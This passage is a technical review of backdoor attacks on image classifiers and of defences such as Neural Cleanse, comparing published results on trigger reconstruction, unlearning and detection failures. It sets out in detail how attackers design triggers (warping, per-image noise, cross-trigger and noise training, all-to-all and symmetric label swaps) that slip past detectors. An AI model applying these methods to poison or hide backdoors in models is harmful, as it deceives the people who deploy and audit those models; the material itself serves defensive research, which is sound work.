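*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) tested a repair that failed even with the planted trigger. The method leaves the model's weights alone and edits its features, the numbers computed just before the output layer. It compares the features of the same images with and without the trigger, finds the direction in which the trigger shifts them most, and removes that direction. On CIFAR-10, the best setting left an ASR of 13.9% for BadNets, 68.3% for WaNet, 88.8% for Blended and 94.1% for SIG, which overlays a wave pattern on the image.

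Finding the wrong direction was not the problem. In all four cases the direction pointed almost exactly toward the target class. But the edit changes a label only if

m − (δₜ + δₒ) < 0

Here m is the target class's lead over the next-best class, δₜ is how far the edit lowers the target's score, and δₒ is how far it raises the best score among the other classes. With a lead of 5, an edit that lowers the target by 3 and raises another class by 1 doesn't change the label. The expression averaged −0.667 for BadNets, 0.108 for WaNet, 0.444 for Blended and 0.754 for SIG, and the share of images whose label changed fell in the same order, from 86% for BadNets to 6% for SIG. As in the four-pixel example, the repair weakened the trigger's effect but not by enough. These figures don't carry over to fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues removed their backdoors almost completely by fine-tuning with the planted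 trigger.

Results for Yu's own defence show why it is useful to report detection and repair separately. The defence checks each incoming image for unusual features and moves those features toward the average of the other classes. On one architecture, VGG16-BN, it detected only 10% of triggered images, and the ASR stayed at 89%. When the attacker trained the model to resist the defence, the defence detected 97% of triggered images, but the ASR was still 99.6%. Although the ASRs are similar, the defence needs a better detector in the first case and a better correction in the second.

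### Detection depends on the model as well as the trigger

Neural Cleanse can also miss the small, fixed patches it was designed for. In some models this follows from the arithmetic of the outlier test. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, prove that it can never flag a model with only two classes. Suppose the two mask sizes are 10 and 90. Their median is 50, and both lie 40 away from it, so the median absolute deviation is also 40. The anomaly index is then

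40 / (1.4826 × 40) = 0.67

The distance cancels out, so the index is 0.67 for any two unequal sizes, far below the threshold of 2. The test would therefore miss even an obvious backdoor in a two-class model, such as a spam filter or a classifier that labels scans "tumour" or "no tumour".

The test works only slightly better with three classes. If the target's mask is the smallest, the target's index exceeds 2 only when the gap between the smallest and middle masks is more than about three times the gap between the middle and largest masks. The test needs enough clean classes to establish a normal mask size.

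The depth of the network also matters. Qiu and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored version of each of four large networks on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB. The trigger was a white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the image, and its ASR was above 99% in every backdoored model. Neural Cleanse distinguished the two versions in only one of the eight pairs, the 19-layer VGG19 on CIFAR-10. It passed both versions in five pairs and flagged both in the other two. The other three networks have 101 to 152 layers, and the gap between the anomaly indices of clean and backdoored models tended to shrink with depth. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the more abstract features of deep networks make the search for a trigger harder. With one pair per combination, the experiment can't show how often this happens, but it rules out an unusual trigger as the cause.

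The search for a trigger can also fail. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes runs of Neural Cleanse that got stuck in a local optimum and missed a patch backdoor, and others that found a nearly perfect trigger for a class nobody had poisoned.

Both kinds of detection miss occur with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them. In *We must protect the Transformers*, Raj, Roy and colleagues backdoored two of these models, ViT and DeiT. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse flagged the wrong class in both models because several classes had small masks, some smaller than the target's. On CIFAR-10, the anomaly indices were 1.71 and 1.31, too low for it to flag any class. The indices exceeded the threshold on both datasets for an ordinary convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and two hybrids that combine convolution with the transformer's attention mechanism.

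In the hybrids, a defence that passes the detection step may still fail to remove the backdoor. Raj and colleagues listed the 100 neurons that responded most strongly to the planted trigger and did the same for the reconstructed one. The lists shared 59% of their neurons in the convolutional network and 45% in ResNet-18, but only 14% and 17% in the hybrids. If unlearning the reconstructed trigger carries over to the planted one through shared neurons, as the results of Wang and colleagues suggest, it should work less well in the hybrids.

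Raj and colleagues ran a comparison that could test this, unlearning the planted trigger in one copy of each model and the reconstructed one in another, but they report the models' accuracy and not the ASR. In one hybrid on GTSRB, accuracy was 74% after unlearning the reconstruction and 95% after unlearning the planted trigger. Unlearning the poorer pattern evidently did more damage to the model, but whether the planted trigger still worked is unknown. Wu and colleagues measured the ASR in a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and Neural Cleanse lowered it substantially. However, accuracy also fell, and fine-tuning on clean images had the same two effects, so this result doesn't show how much unlearning the reconstructed trigger contributed.

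### How much do the benchmark figures vary?

More recent tests show that other defences' results also depend heavily on the particular models. Yu ran NAD and i-BAU from BackdoorBench on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, as Zhu and colleagues had, but used a slightly different network, ResNet-18, and newly trained backdoors. Yu's figures are averages over three seeds.

| Defence and attack | ASR in Zhu and colleagues | ASR in Yu |
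|---|---|---|
| NAD, BadNets | 1.96% | 10.4% |
| NAD, Blended | 47.64% | 17.1% |
| NAD, WaNet | 0.73% | 94.7% |
| i-BAU, BadNets | 4.48% | 25.9% |
| i-BAU, Blended | 26.83% | 58.1% |
| i-BAU, WaNet | 0.88% | 82.4% |

Both defences removed WaNet almost completely in one study and left it largely intact in the other. The two networks have closely related architectures, so the way the attacker trained the backdoor may matter more than the architecture, but the studies differ in too many details to tell. It is therefore safest to limit any claim that an attack "survives" a defence to particular trained models. Yu's comparison has no figure for Neural Cleanse because the runs produced no usable logs.

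In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found similar instability on a larger scale. They reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. In ten repeated trials of one BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. Many defences that worked on handwritten digits failed on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They either left the backdoor in place or reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so they acknowledge that their results probably understate what some defences can do.

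Published evaluations rarely expose these problems. About 73% of the defences in the review were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks, and the newest of the top five dates from 2021. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence.

Abad and colleagues also tested detection separately, running Neural Cleanse and two newer methods, Unicorn and BAN, on ten poisoned models. The methods detected BadNets across different architectures but missed Narcissus, an attack that poisons images without changing their labels. On MNIST, however, Narcissus had a low ASR, so failing to detect it there is little evidence against the methods. On average, they did slightly better on ResNet-18, the kind of network researchers most often use to develop defences.

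## What happens when the trigger changes with each image or bends the image?

A trigger that changes from image to image, or that bends the image, does not fit the stamping formula x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ with a single mask m and pattern Δ. Neural Cleanse mostly missed backdoors with such triggers in the papers that introduced them. In later benchmarks, however, unlearning a fixed pattern removed some of these backdoors, so unlearning can sometimes work even when the search cannot reconstruct the trigger.

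### A different pattern for each image

In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) use a neural network, called a generator, to produce a mask and a pattern for each image. The attacker applies them to the image with the same formula that Neural Cleanse uses. Each triggered image therefore fits the formula on its own, but Neural Cleanse searches for a single mask m and pattern Δ that work on all the clean images together.

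The attacker has to control the whole training process, because the classifier and the pattern generator are trained together. Each training image has a 0.1 probability of getting its own trigger and the target label, and a 0.1 probability of getting a trigger made for a different image while keeping its correct label. The other images stay clean. Nguyen and Tran call the second case the cross-trigger mode, and it penalises the classifier for reacting to another image's trigger.

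The generator also has to produce patterns that really differ. For two images x and x' with patterns g(x) and g(x'), the training adds the loss

‖x − x'‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x')‖

which is large when different images get similar patterns. Without this diversity loss, the generator returned the same pattern for every image. The classifier then had to assign the same stamped image to both the target class and its correct class, and the training failed. Without the cross-trigger mode, training succeeded, but a trigger made for one image also worked on the others.

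With both parts in place, the CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 94.65% of clean images correctly and had an ASR of 99.32%. It also labelled 88.16% of images correctly when they carried a trigger made for another image. A trigger therefore fails on most images it wasn't made for, although it causes some errors.

### A message hidden in the image

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack, called SSBA in the benchmarks, that needs no control over training. It borrows a technique for hiding data in pictures, in which an encoder network takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns a nearly identical image that contains the string. A second network learns to read the string back, while the encoder also learns to keep the visible changes small. The attacker then runs some of the training images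 through the finished encoder and gives them the target label.

The string is the same every time, but the faint noise that carries it varies from image to image, so no fixed Δ can reproduce it exactly. However, the classifier is never trained on correctly labeled images that carry another image's noise, so training does not specifically teach it to distinguish an image's own noise from another's.

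Li and colleagues tested this by adding the noise from one image to another. In a model for 200 classes of ImageNet photographs, the borrowed noise had an ASR of 23.3%, compared with 99.5% for the image's own noise. In a model that recognises 100 celebrities, the borrowed noise worked 98.1% of the time, which Li and colleagues suggest is because faces resemble each other. Although the face model's trigger varies from image to image, the noise from a typical photograph works on almost all the others, so for a defender this backdoor is much closer to one with a fixed trigger than the name "sample-specific" implies.

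### Noise learned together with the classifier

The attacker can also let the training find the trigger. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) do this in *LIRA*, where the triggered image is

T(x) = x + g(x)

and the generator g may change each pixel by at most 0.005, or 1/200 of the range from black to white. For 50 epochs, the training alternates between two tasks. It adjusts the generator so that its noise pushes images into the target class, and it adjusts the classifier to handle clean images correctly while accepting the noise as a trigger. The generator then stays fixed while the classifier trains further. The resulting models had an ASR of 100% on all four datasets. When 40 people tried to tell triggered traffic signs from genuine ones, they were wrong 50.4% of the time, so they might as well have guessed. In the *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, Doan and colleagues report that even a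 limit of 0.002 gave a nearly optimal attack.

The search would detect such faint noise if it were the same in every image. Mixing a mid-grey pixel with white at m = 0.01 changes it by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Doing this to all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image takes a mask of size 10, which is smaller than the 16-pixel white square in Wang and colleagues' digit model. The search could therefore roughly imitate a fixed version of the noise with a small mask. LIRA's noise is harder to imitate because it varies from image to image. But LIRA has no cross-trigger mode, so its training doesn't guarantee that noise made for one image fails on another.

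### Bending the image

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduced an attack whose trigger is a slight distortion of the image. The attack spreads a 4×4 grid of control points over the image and gives each point a small random shift. It scales the shifts to a chosen average strength, then interpolates smoothly between the points to get a shift for every pixel. Together, these shifts form the warping field. Each pixel of the triggered image takes its colour from the shifted location in the original, or from a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels if that location lies between pixels.

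The attacker uses the same warping field for every image, but the field's effect on a pixel depends on the pixels around it. Suppose the field gives one pixel the colour found halfway between it and its left neighbour, so its new value is the average of the two. The table shows the result in three images, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

| Image | Left neighbour | Pixel before | Pixel after | Change |
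|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark object to the left | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Even background | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Brighter object to the left | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |

The stamping formula calculates a pixel's new value from its old value alone. The old value is 0.8 in all three images, so the new value is (1 − m)·0.8 + m·Δ in each, whatever m and Δ are. The warp, however, produces 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. A larger mask would not help, and neither would adding a fixed amount to the pixel, because the warp changes it by a different amount in each image.

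A fixed pattern cannot reproduce the warp, but it might still set off the backdoor, because the classifier may have learned something simpler than the warp. Nguyen and Tran found this when they trained WaNet in the usual way. The classifier reacted to small pixel-level artefacts of the warping, and Neural Cleanse could activate the backdoor with a few scattered points.

They therefore added a noise mode. About 20% of the training images get the planted warp plus random extra shifts and keep their correct labels. These images contain similar artefacts, so the classifier has to learn the particular warp rather than the artefacts. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model had an attack success rate of 99.55%, but it correctly labelled 93.55% of the randomly warped images and 94.15% of the clean ones. For the target class "airplane", Neural Cleanse now returned a large pattern shaped somewhat like an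 airplane, as it does for a clean model.

### The original tests against Neural Cleanse

Input-Aware, WaNet and LIRA all stayed below the anomaly index of 2 that marks a backdoor. They did so on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and WaNet and LIRA each passed on a fourth dataset as well. The papers show these scores mainly as charts. On digits and CIFAR-10, WaNet and LIRA had even lower scores than clean models. (Doan and colleagues state the rule backwards, with an index below 2 indicating a backdoor, but their conclusion that LIRA passes follows the correct rule.)

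Li and colleagues report a lower index for SSBA than for BadNets or an attack using a faint, blended version of the same patch. The search returned something like the planted white square for those two attacks, but only a meaningless pattern for SSBA.

When Nguyen and Tran trained Input-Aware without the cross-trigger mode, its anomaly index was 9.43, far above the detection threshold. WaNet without the noise mode was also detected. Varying the pattern or bending the image was therefore not enough to avoid detection. The attacker also had to teach the classifier to ignore similar triggers, so that no small fixed pattern would activate the backdoor.

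All these tests concern detection, not unlearning. None of the four papers reports whether the planted trigger still works after a defender who knows the target class unlearns the best pattern the search can find for that class.

### Unlearning a fixed pattern anyway

Later benchmarks ran the full defence on three of these attacks. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) compares Neural Cleanse with fine-tuning on clean images, using BackdoorBench's settings, 10% poisoning and a PreAct-ResNet18 network. The second dataset, Tiny ImageNet, has small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives the ASR of the planted trigger.

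| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean images | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Input-Aware | 98.26% | 1.72% | 0.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 89.73% | 17.10% | 7.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | SSBA | 97.86% | 74.79% | 0.58% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Input-Aware | 98.85% | 1.65% | 0.09% |
| Tiny ImageNet | WaNet | 99.49% | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SSBA | 97.71% | 91.57% | 53.47% |

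SSBA on CIFAR-10 is the best evidence that unlearning a fixed pattern can disable a trigger that varies. Fine-tuning on clean images left three quarters of the attack intact, while Neural Cleanse brought it close to zero. The stamped images probably made the difference, although the two defences may also differ in their training settings. Unlearning probably worked because the classifier had learned a feature common to all the encoder's noise, as the celebrity model seems to have done. A mask and pattern could activate that feature without resembling the noise in any particular image.

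On Tiny ImageNet, the same combination left SSBA working on more than half of the images. The model's accuracy on clean images fell from 55.22% to 52.47%, which shows that Neural Cleanse did fine-tune it. The backdoor may have survived because the reconstructed pattern was too different from the planted noise, or because the defence flagged the wrong class. The published figures don't include the flagged classes.

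The CIFAR-10 results conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, where Neural Cleanse apparently flagged no class in the WaNet and SSBA models and left them unchanged. Both studies used the same dataset, network and poisoning rate, but their ASRs before the defence differ, so the trained models were not the same. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) gives CIFAR-10 figures for these attacks that are identical to those in the table. It took its models from BackdoorBench's website where they were available, so it most likely reports the same runs and doesn't independently support the low ASRs.

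Detection can also succeed only partly. In a 2023 evaluation on CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse recognised WaNet models as backdoored on two architectures but did not reliably identify the target class. It detected SSBA on three architectures but flagged more than one class. A defender who unlearns every flagged class may still include the right one, but the model loses some accuracy.

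In Arazzi and Nocera's tests, repairs cut the average attack success rate (ASR) of WaNet, which warps the image, from 79% to 31.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 95% to 10.7% on handwritten digits. In these repairs, the defence had already identified the target class. The spread on CIFAR-10 was 35.5 percentage points, so some models kept much more of the backdoor than others. But the warp was only slightly harder to remove than an ordinary patch, which kept an average ASR of 26.8% on CIFAR-10 with a similar spread. These figures don't isolate the effect of unlearning a reconstructed pattern, because for a warp the method often falls back on fine-tuning on clean images.

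### Why does Input-Aware disappear in the benchmarks?

Nguyen and Tran designed Input-Aware to defeat reconstruction, but Neural Cleanse removed the backdoor in all the benchmark runs above and in those of Zhu and colleagues. Fine-tuning on clean images explains most of this, since it brought the ASR below 2% on both datasets and Neural Cleanse lowered it by only one or two more points. The backdoor was evidently easy to remove, so Neural Cleanse may have succeeded without finding anything like the planted triggers.

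This doesn't explain why Neural Cleanse flagged a class at all, when it had found nothing suspicious in the original models. One possible reason is the training setup. Nguyen and Tran trained the classifier and generator together for about 600 epochs, while a more recent benchmark, *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026), uses 75 epochs on CIFAR-10. The Input-Aware model in the table above seems less thoroughly trained than the original, with 90.67% accuracy on clean images compared with 94.65%. It may not have fully learned to reject borrowed patterns. It would then resemble the version without the cross-trigger mode, which Neural Cleanse detects easily. Accuracy on images with borrowed triggers would help settle this, but the benchmark's tables don't include it.

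Incomplete training might also make the backdoor more fragile. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* argues that ordinary fine-tuning often fails because it leaves the weights close to where they started, and that a backdoor weakens as the weights move away. The weights of a model that still has much to learn from clean images should move further. Fine-tuning did raise the CIFAR-10 Input-Aware model's accuracy from 90.67% to 93.12%, and the WaNet model's by a similar amount. On Tiny ImageNet, however, fine-tuning removed both backdoors without raising accuracy, so this can't be the whole explanation.

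Another possibility is that the training that hides these backdoors also weakens them. The cross-trigger and noise modes teach the classifier to react only to a narrow range of triggers, so a small change in the weights could move the planted trigger outside that range. SSBA has no such restriction and survived fine-tuning much better. But BadNets has none either, and fine-tuning cut its ASR to 1.48% on CIFAR-10, so the evidence is mixed.

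The strength of the backdoor probably matters too. In Abad and colleagues' evaluation, retraining alone cut the ASR of SSBA to around 10%, whereas fine-tuning left it at 74.79% in the CIFAR-10 model above. Abad and colleagues poisoned only 2% of the training images, compared with 10% for the CIFAR-10 model, which may have made their backdoor weaker, but their networks and training also differed.

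Nguyen and Tran could easily have missed this fragility in their original papers. They tested Input-Aware and WaNet against pruning and concluded that pruning could not remove either backdoor without ruining the model. They describe removing neurons step by step but mention no retraining afterwards. In the later CIFAR-10 benchmark, fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, left Input-Aware with an attack success rate of 0.04% and a clean accuracy of 91.74%.

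Input-Aware does survive some other defences. On Tiny ImageNet, its ASR was still 62.92% after fine-pruning and 72.98% after i-BAU. On CIFAR-10, i-BAU left an ASR of 27.08% in one benchmark and 0.02% in Zhu and colleagues' runs. Whether Input-Aware survives thus depends on the trained model and the defence, not only on the trigger's design.

A low ASR is also measured only on the exact triggers that the generator makes. Zhu and colleagues took an Input-Aware model that Neural Cleanse had repaired and searched for a small change, at most 0.05 per pixel, to add to the triggers. Adding it raised the ASR from 0.70% to 92.04%. They call such backdoors dormant. But on clean CIFAR-10 models with the same network, their search reached an average ASR of 85%, so most of this success does not require a leftover backdoor.

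## What happens when there are several triggers or several target classes?

An attacker can hinder the search even with ordinary white squares as triggers, by planting several of them or by changing which labels they lead to. The basic search looks for one pattern that sends images from every class to one label. The table shows how well four arrangements fit that description in a model with ten classes and a backdoor that always works. For a given target class, the middle column gives the share of images from the other nine classes that one planted trigger sends there.

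| Arrangement | Share sent to the target class | What the search for that class returns |
|---|---|---|
| Several triggers for one class | 100% | One of the triggers, or something close to it |
| A separate trigger for each of many classes | 100% | The right trigger, but the class may not stand out |
| All-to-all attack | 11% | Some other pattern |
| A trigger that works on one source class | 11% | Some other pattern |

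### Several triggers for one class

Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model with nine white 4×4 squares as triggers, one in each corner, one at each edge and one in the centre. All nine led to the same label, and each had an ASR above 90%. The search favours a single square, because one is enough and a second would add to the size penalty. One run of detection and unlearning therefore disabled one square and left the others working. After three runs, all nine had an ASR below 5%. Similar tests reduced the ASR to below 1% for handwritten digits, below 4% for PubFig and below 5% for YouTube Face.

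Since the first run disabled only one square, the next two must have disabled the other eight. Unlearning one square evidently weakened others that the search had not returned. This is plausible for identical squares, which the network processes with the same filters. Nine very different triggers might well have needed more runs. Reese and colleagues still list several triggers with one target label among the cases where trigger inversion can work poorly.

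Wang and colleagues knew that three runs were enough because they could test the nine planted squares. A defender doesn't know how many triggers there are and has to decide from the search results when to stop. The obvious rule is to continue until the pattern for the class is no longer unusually small. To apply it, the defender must know how large the pattern would be if the class had no backdoor. A clean model trained for the same task would show this, but a defender who had one could use it instead of the suspect one. The usual substitute is the size of the patterns for the other classes, which works only if most of those classes are clean.

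Finding another working pattern also doesn't prove that another planted trigger remains. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues unlearned patterns they had found by searching, then searched the repaired models again and found more. A defender who waits until no pattern works may therefore never finish. Stopping after one failed search is also risky because the search may have got stuck, so it makes sense to repeat it from several random starting points. The defender also needs held-out clean images to measure how much each extra round reduces accuracy.

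### A separate trigger for each of many classes

Wang and colleagues also gave each target class its own trigger, with a distinctive colour pattern. The digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models could learn a trigger for every class without losing accuracy, but the YouTube Face model's average attack success rate (ASR) dropped noticeably once more than 15.6% of the classes had triggers.

Detection in the traffic-sign model became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. The limit was 3 of 10 classes for digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face. The outlier test fails because the backdoored classes change the standard it compares them with. If the mask sizes of the clean classes follow a normal distribution and every backdoored class lies three standard deviations below their mean, a single backdoored class has an anomaly index of about 3. Eight backdoored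 classes among 43 lower the median and increase the typical distance from it, so the index falls to about 2.0, at the threshold. With nine, it falls to about 1.9.

Although detection failed, the search still recovered the correct trigger for every backdoored class, and those triggers were all smaller than the patterns for clean classes. A defender could therefore skip the outlier test and unlearn one pattern for each class. When Wang and colleagues did this in a traffic-sign model with backdoors in all 43 classes, the average ASR fell to 2.83%.

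An average over 43 triggers can hide one that still works, though, because a trigger that worked every time would add only 100/43, or 2.3 percentage points. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) give separate figures for each trigger in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*. They trained models with seven different triggers, each with its own target class, and gave the defender 5,000 clean images. Besides Neural Cleanse, they tested TABOR and DeepInspect, which also reconstruct triggers and unlearn them. Every trigger had an ASR of at least 94.5% before any defence, and the table gives the ASR after each one.

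| Trigger | CIFAR-10, TABOR | CIFAR-10, DeepInspect | GTSRB, Neural Cleanse | GTSRB, TABOR | GTSRB, DeepInspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets white square | 9.16% | 72.60% | 6.61% | 10.29% | 0.47% |
| Trojan square | 19.56% | 13.78% | 2.79% | 2.33% | 6.26% |
| Trojan watermark | 28.02% | 9.68% | 4.00% | 3.86% | 3.60% |
| Blended picture | 50.84% | 48.84% | 46.89% | 45.91% | 22.66% |
| Smooth pattern | 89.70% | 30.58% | 8.56% | 15.28% | 6.92% |
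| Invisible, few pixels | 80.96% | 23.78% | 1.31% | 1.06% | 5.15% |
| Invisible, low total strength | 6.52% | 13.34% | 5.94% | 4.52% | 5.43% |
| Average | 40.68% | 30.37% | 10.87% | 11.89% | 7.21% |

Neural Cleanse has no column for CIFAR-10 because it detected no trigger there. Seven of the ten classes were targets, so the clean classes were the minority. On GTSRB, seven of the 43 classes were targets, which is just within the limit that Wang and colleagues found, and Neural Cleanse detected backdoors. Its average there of 10.87% comes largely from the blended picture trigger, which still worked on nearly half of the images.

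Some of these triggers survive because of their own design, others because the model contains other triggers. TABOR left the blended picture's ASR at 33.32% even when it was the only trigger in a GTSRB model. By contrast, TABOR cut the ASR of the invisible trigger with few pixels to 8.16% when it was the only trigger in a CIFAR-10 model, but left it at 80.96% when there were six others. Zeng and colleagues regard 10% on CIFAR-10 as chance level, so TABOR had completely removed the backdoor from the single-trigger model. In the model with seven triggers, it probably missed this trigger's target class, though the ASR alone can't confirm this.

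Repairing many classes can also reduce accuracy on clean images. For the GTSRB model, Neural Cleanse lowered it from 97.18% to 68.72% and TABOR lowered it to 76.38%. DeepInspect raised it to 99.33%, so the loss isn't inevitable. Still, advice to unlearn a pattern for every class as a precaution should include a check on accuracy. Zeng and colleagues' own method, i-BAU, doesn't flag classes first. It left an average attack success rate of 12.96% on CIFAR-10 and 4.18% on GTSRB, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.96% to 77.44%.

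### The all-to-all attack

In an all-to-all attack, one trigger sends each class to a different label. In the usual version, the model labels a triggered 3 as 4, a triggered 4 as 5 and a triggered 9 as 0. The ASR here is the share of triggered images that receive the label the attacker chose for their class.

Consider the search for class 4, using 100 images from each of the other nine classes. If the planted trigger always works, it turns the 100 images of a 3 into "4" and sends the other 800 elsewhere. Its success rate towards "4" is therefore

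100 / 900 = 11.1%

Wang and colleagues' search requires a trigger to send more than 99% of the images, or at least 892 of the 900, to the label being tested. The planted trigger misses this by almost 800 images, so the search cannot return it, however small it is. The mask has to grow instead, much as it would in a clean model. This happens for every label, so none stands out as having an unusually small mask.

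Lowering the requirement to 10% would not solve the problem, because even in a clean model, a small pattern that turned most 9s into "4"s would then meet it. The search would find suspicious patterns in models without a backdoor.

The problem can arise with only two target classes. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which one trigger leads to anything from two to all ten of the CIFAR-10 classes. In one of its two-target examples, the trigger turns cats, dogs and frogs into "truck" and everything else into "dog". It sends seven of the nine classes other than "dog" to "dog" (78%) and three of the nine other than "truck" to "truck" (33%), both far below 99%.

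They planted a 3×3 white square in 0.6% of the training images and ran Neural Cleanse on five separately trained models for each number of target classes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ASR afterwards. In the middle column, the attacker assigned labels at random or, for ten targets, relabeled each class as the next one. In the last column, the attacker grouped similar classes together and gave each group a dissimilar label. The model learns this kind of assignment more easily.

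| Target classes | Usual assignment | Optimised assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.3% ± 29.9 | 26.5% ± 27.3 |
| 5 | 70.4% ± 16.8 | 79.4% ± 7.4 |
| 8 | 73.8% ± 6.7 | 81.0% ± 1.0 |
| 10 | 68.1% ± 10.8 | 72.5% ± 14.1 |

With ten targets and the usual assignment, the defence achieved little, since undefended models had an average ASR of 75.9% at a slightly lower poisoning rate. The masks were similar in size across all classes, and Wang, Tian and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse classified the models as clean. With two targets, the defence sometimes succeeded, which made the standard deviation about as large as the mean, so the mean of 30.3% is not a typical result.

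Zeng and colleagues found the same weakness in a CIFAR-10 model whose backdoor made it label each class as the next one. Neural Cleanse lowered the ASR only from 85.02% to 82.88%. Accuracy fell by one percentage point, so Neural Cleanse must have flagged something and fine-tuned the model, but this barely changed the ASR. TABOR found no trigger, and DeepInspect lowered the ASR to 56.38%. On GTSRB, TABOR lowered the ASR only from 95.42% to 47.07%.

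Repairs that make no assumption about the number of targets did much better. In the same two models, i-BAU left ASRs of 10.46% and 0.04%, though accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by six points. *MM-BD* (2022) describes such a repair for a variant in which each pair of source and target classes has its own patch. Over ten CIFAR-10 models, it left an average ASR of 1.7%, with 89.3% accuracy.

### A trigger that works on only some classes

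If the trigger turns 3s into "4"s and does nothing to other digits, the search for class 4 has the same problem. The planted trigger works on only one of the nine other digits, or 11.1%, so the search has to return something else. The other classes are clean this time, but class 4 won't stand out from them if its mask is also large.

The attacker may not manage to confine the trigger to one class. A model trained to misclassify triggered images from one class often misclassifies those from other classes too, an effect that *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) calls "collateral damage". The more this happens, the more the trigger resembles an ordinary one that the basic search can find. An attacker can reduce the effect by adding triggered images from the other classes with their correct labels, much as Input-Aware does in its cross-trigger mode.

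### Searching every pair of classes

A defender can deal with both kinds of attack by searching each pair of source and target classes separately, as Wang and colleagues did for one backdoor in a digit model. On images of 3s alone, the planted trigger makes the model label nearly all of them "4", so it meets the required success rate again. In an all-to-all attack, though, the model has to recognise a 3 before it can label it "4", so the ASR rarely exceeds the model's ordinary accuracy. If the model recognises only 86% of the images, a search that requires 99% success will miss the planted trigger even for the right pair. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, therefore recommend a required rate that is not clearly above the model's accuracy, and use 90%.

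Checking every pair of source and target classes in a model with n classes takes n × (n − 1) searches, which is 90 for ten classes, 1,806 for GTSRB and about 1.6 million for YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues measured 14.6 seconds per search for YouTube Face, so checking every pair would take about nine months on one graphics processor. They suggested a divide-and-conquer version to reduce the computation, but left its evaluation to later work.

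Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, report that Neural Cleanse could not finish a pairwise scan of a 23-class model in 15 hours. Their method tries each pair of classes briefly, then repeatedly picks one to continue with, favouring pairs whose reconstructed trigger is small or shrinking fast. Because the choice is partly random, a pair that starts badly can still get another turn. Sun and colleagues avoid trying each target. Their search alters images to move them away from their own class and records which classes they end up in. If the model has a backdoor, its target class is an unusually common destination. They report that the search detected all six kinds of attack they tried, including one with several triggers and two that tie the trigger to features of the source images.

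Pairwise search also raises many false alarms. Two classes may be so similar that a small change turns one into the other without any backdoor. When Xiang and colleagues applied a plain outlier test to all pairs in ten clean CIFAR-10 models, it flagged every model. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) describes an all-to-all attack in which the test flagged both the true pair 0→1 and the false pair 8→1. The defence kept 0→1 because its pattern was smaller.

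Shen and colleagues also check the opposite direction. Natural similarity usually works both ways, whereas a backdoor from class 13 to class 1 gives no easy route from 1 to 13. An attacker could evade this check by planting backdoors in both directions. In the optimised ten-target assignment that Wang, Tian and colleagues print, every class is swapped with another, so cats become ships and ships become cats, for instance. The symmetry check would probably misclassify these pairs as naturally similar.

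UMD instead uses how well reconstructed patterns transfer between pairs of source and target classes. In an all-to-all attack, every planted pair shares one trigger, so a pattern reconstructed for 3→4 should also turn 7s into "8"s. A natural pattern that makes a 9 look like a 4 should not have that effect. Xiang and colleagues measure how well each pair's pattern works for every other pair, select the group whose patterns transfer best to one another, and test whether those patterns are unusually small. The table compares the share of CIFAR-10 models that Neural Cleanse and UMD flagged.

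| Models | Neural Cleanse | UMD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40% | 10% |
| All classes to one target | 55% | 90% |
| Two source classes, two targets | 20% | 90% |
| Five source classes, five targets | 20% | 95% |
| Eight source classes, eight targets | 30% | 85% |
| All-to-all, random assignment | 30% | 95% |

Neural Cleanse flagged clean models more often than models with several targets, so it was useless for detecting the latter. UMD also detected eight of ten backdoors with a single source and a single target, although it always selects at least two source-target pairs. Xiang and colleagues attribute the second pair to collateral damage. A modified version of UMD, tested on ten models with three separate triggers and three targets each, found 28 of the 30 triggers and raised two false alarms.

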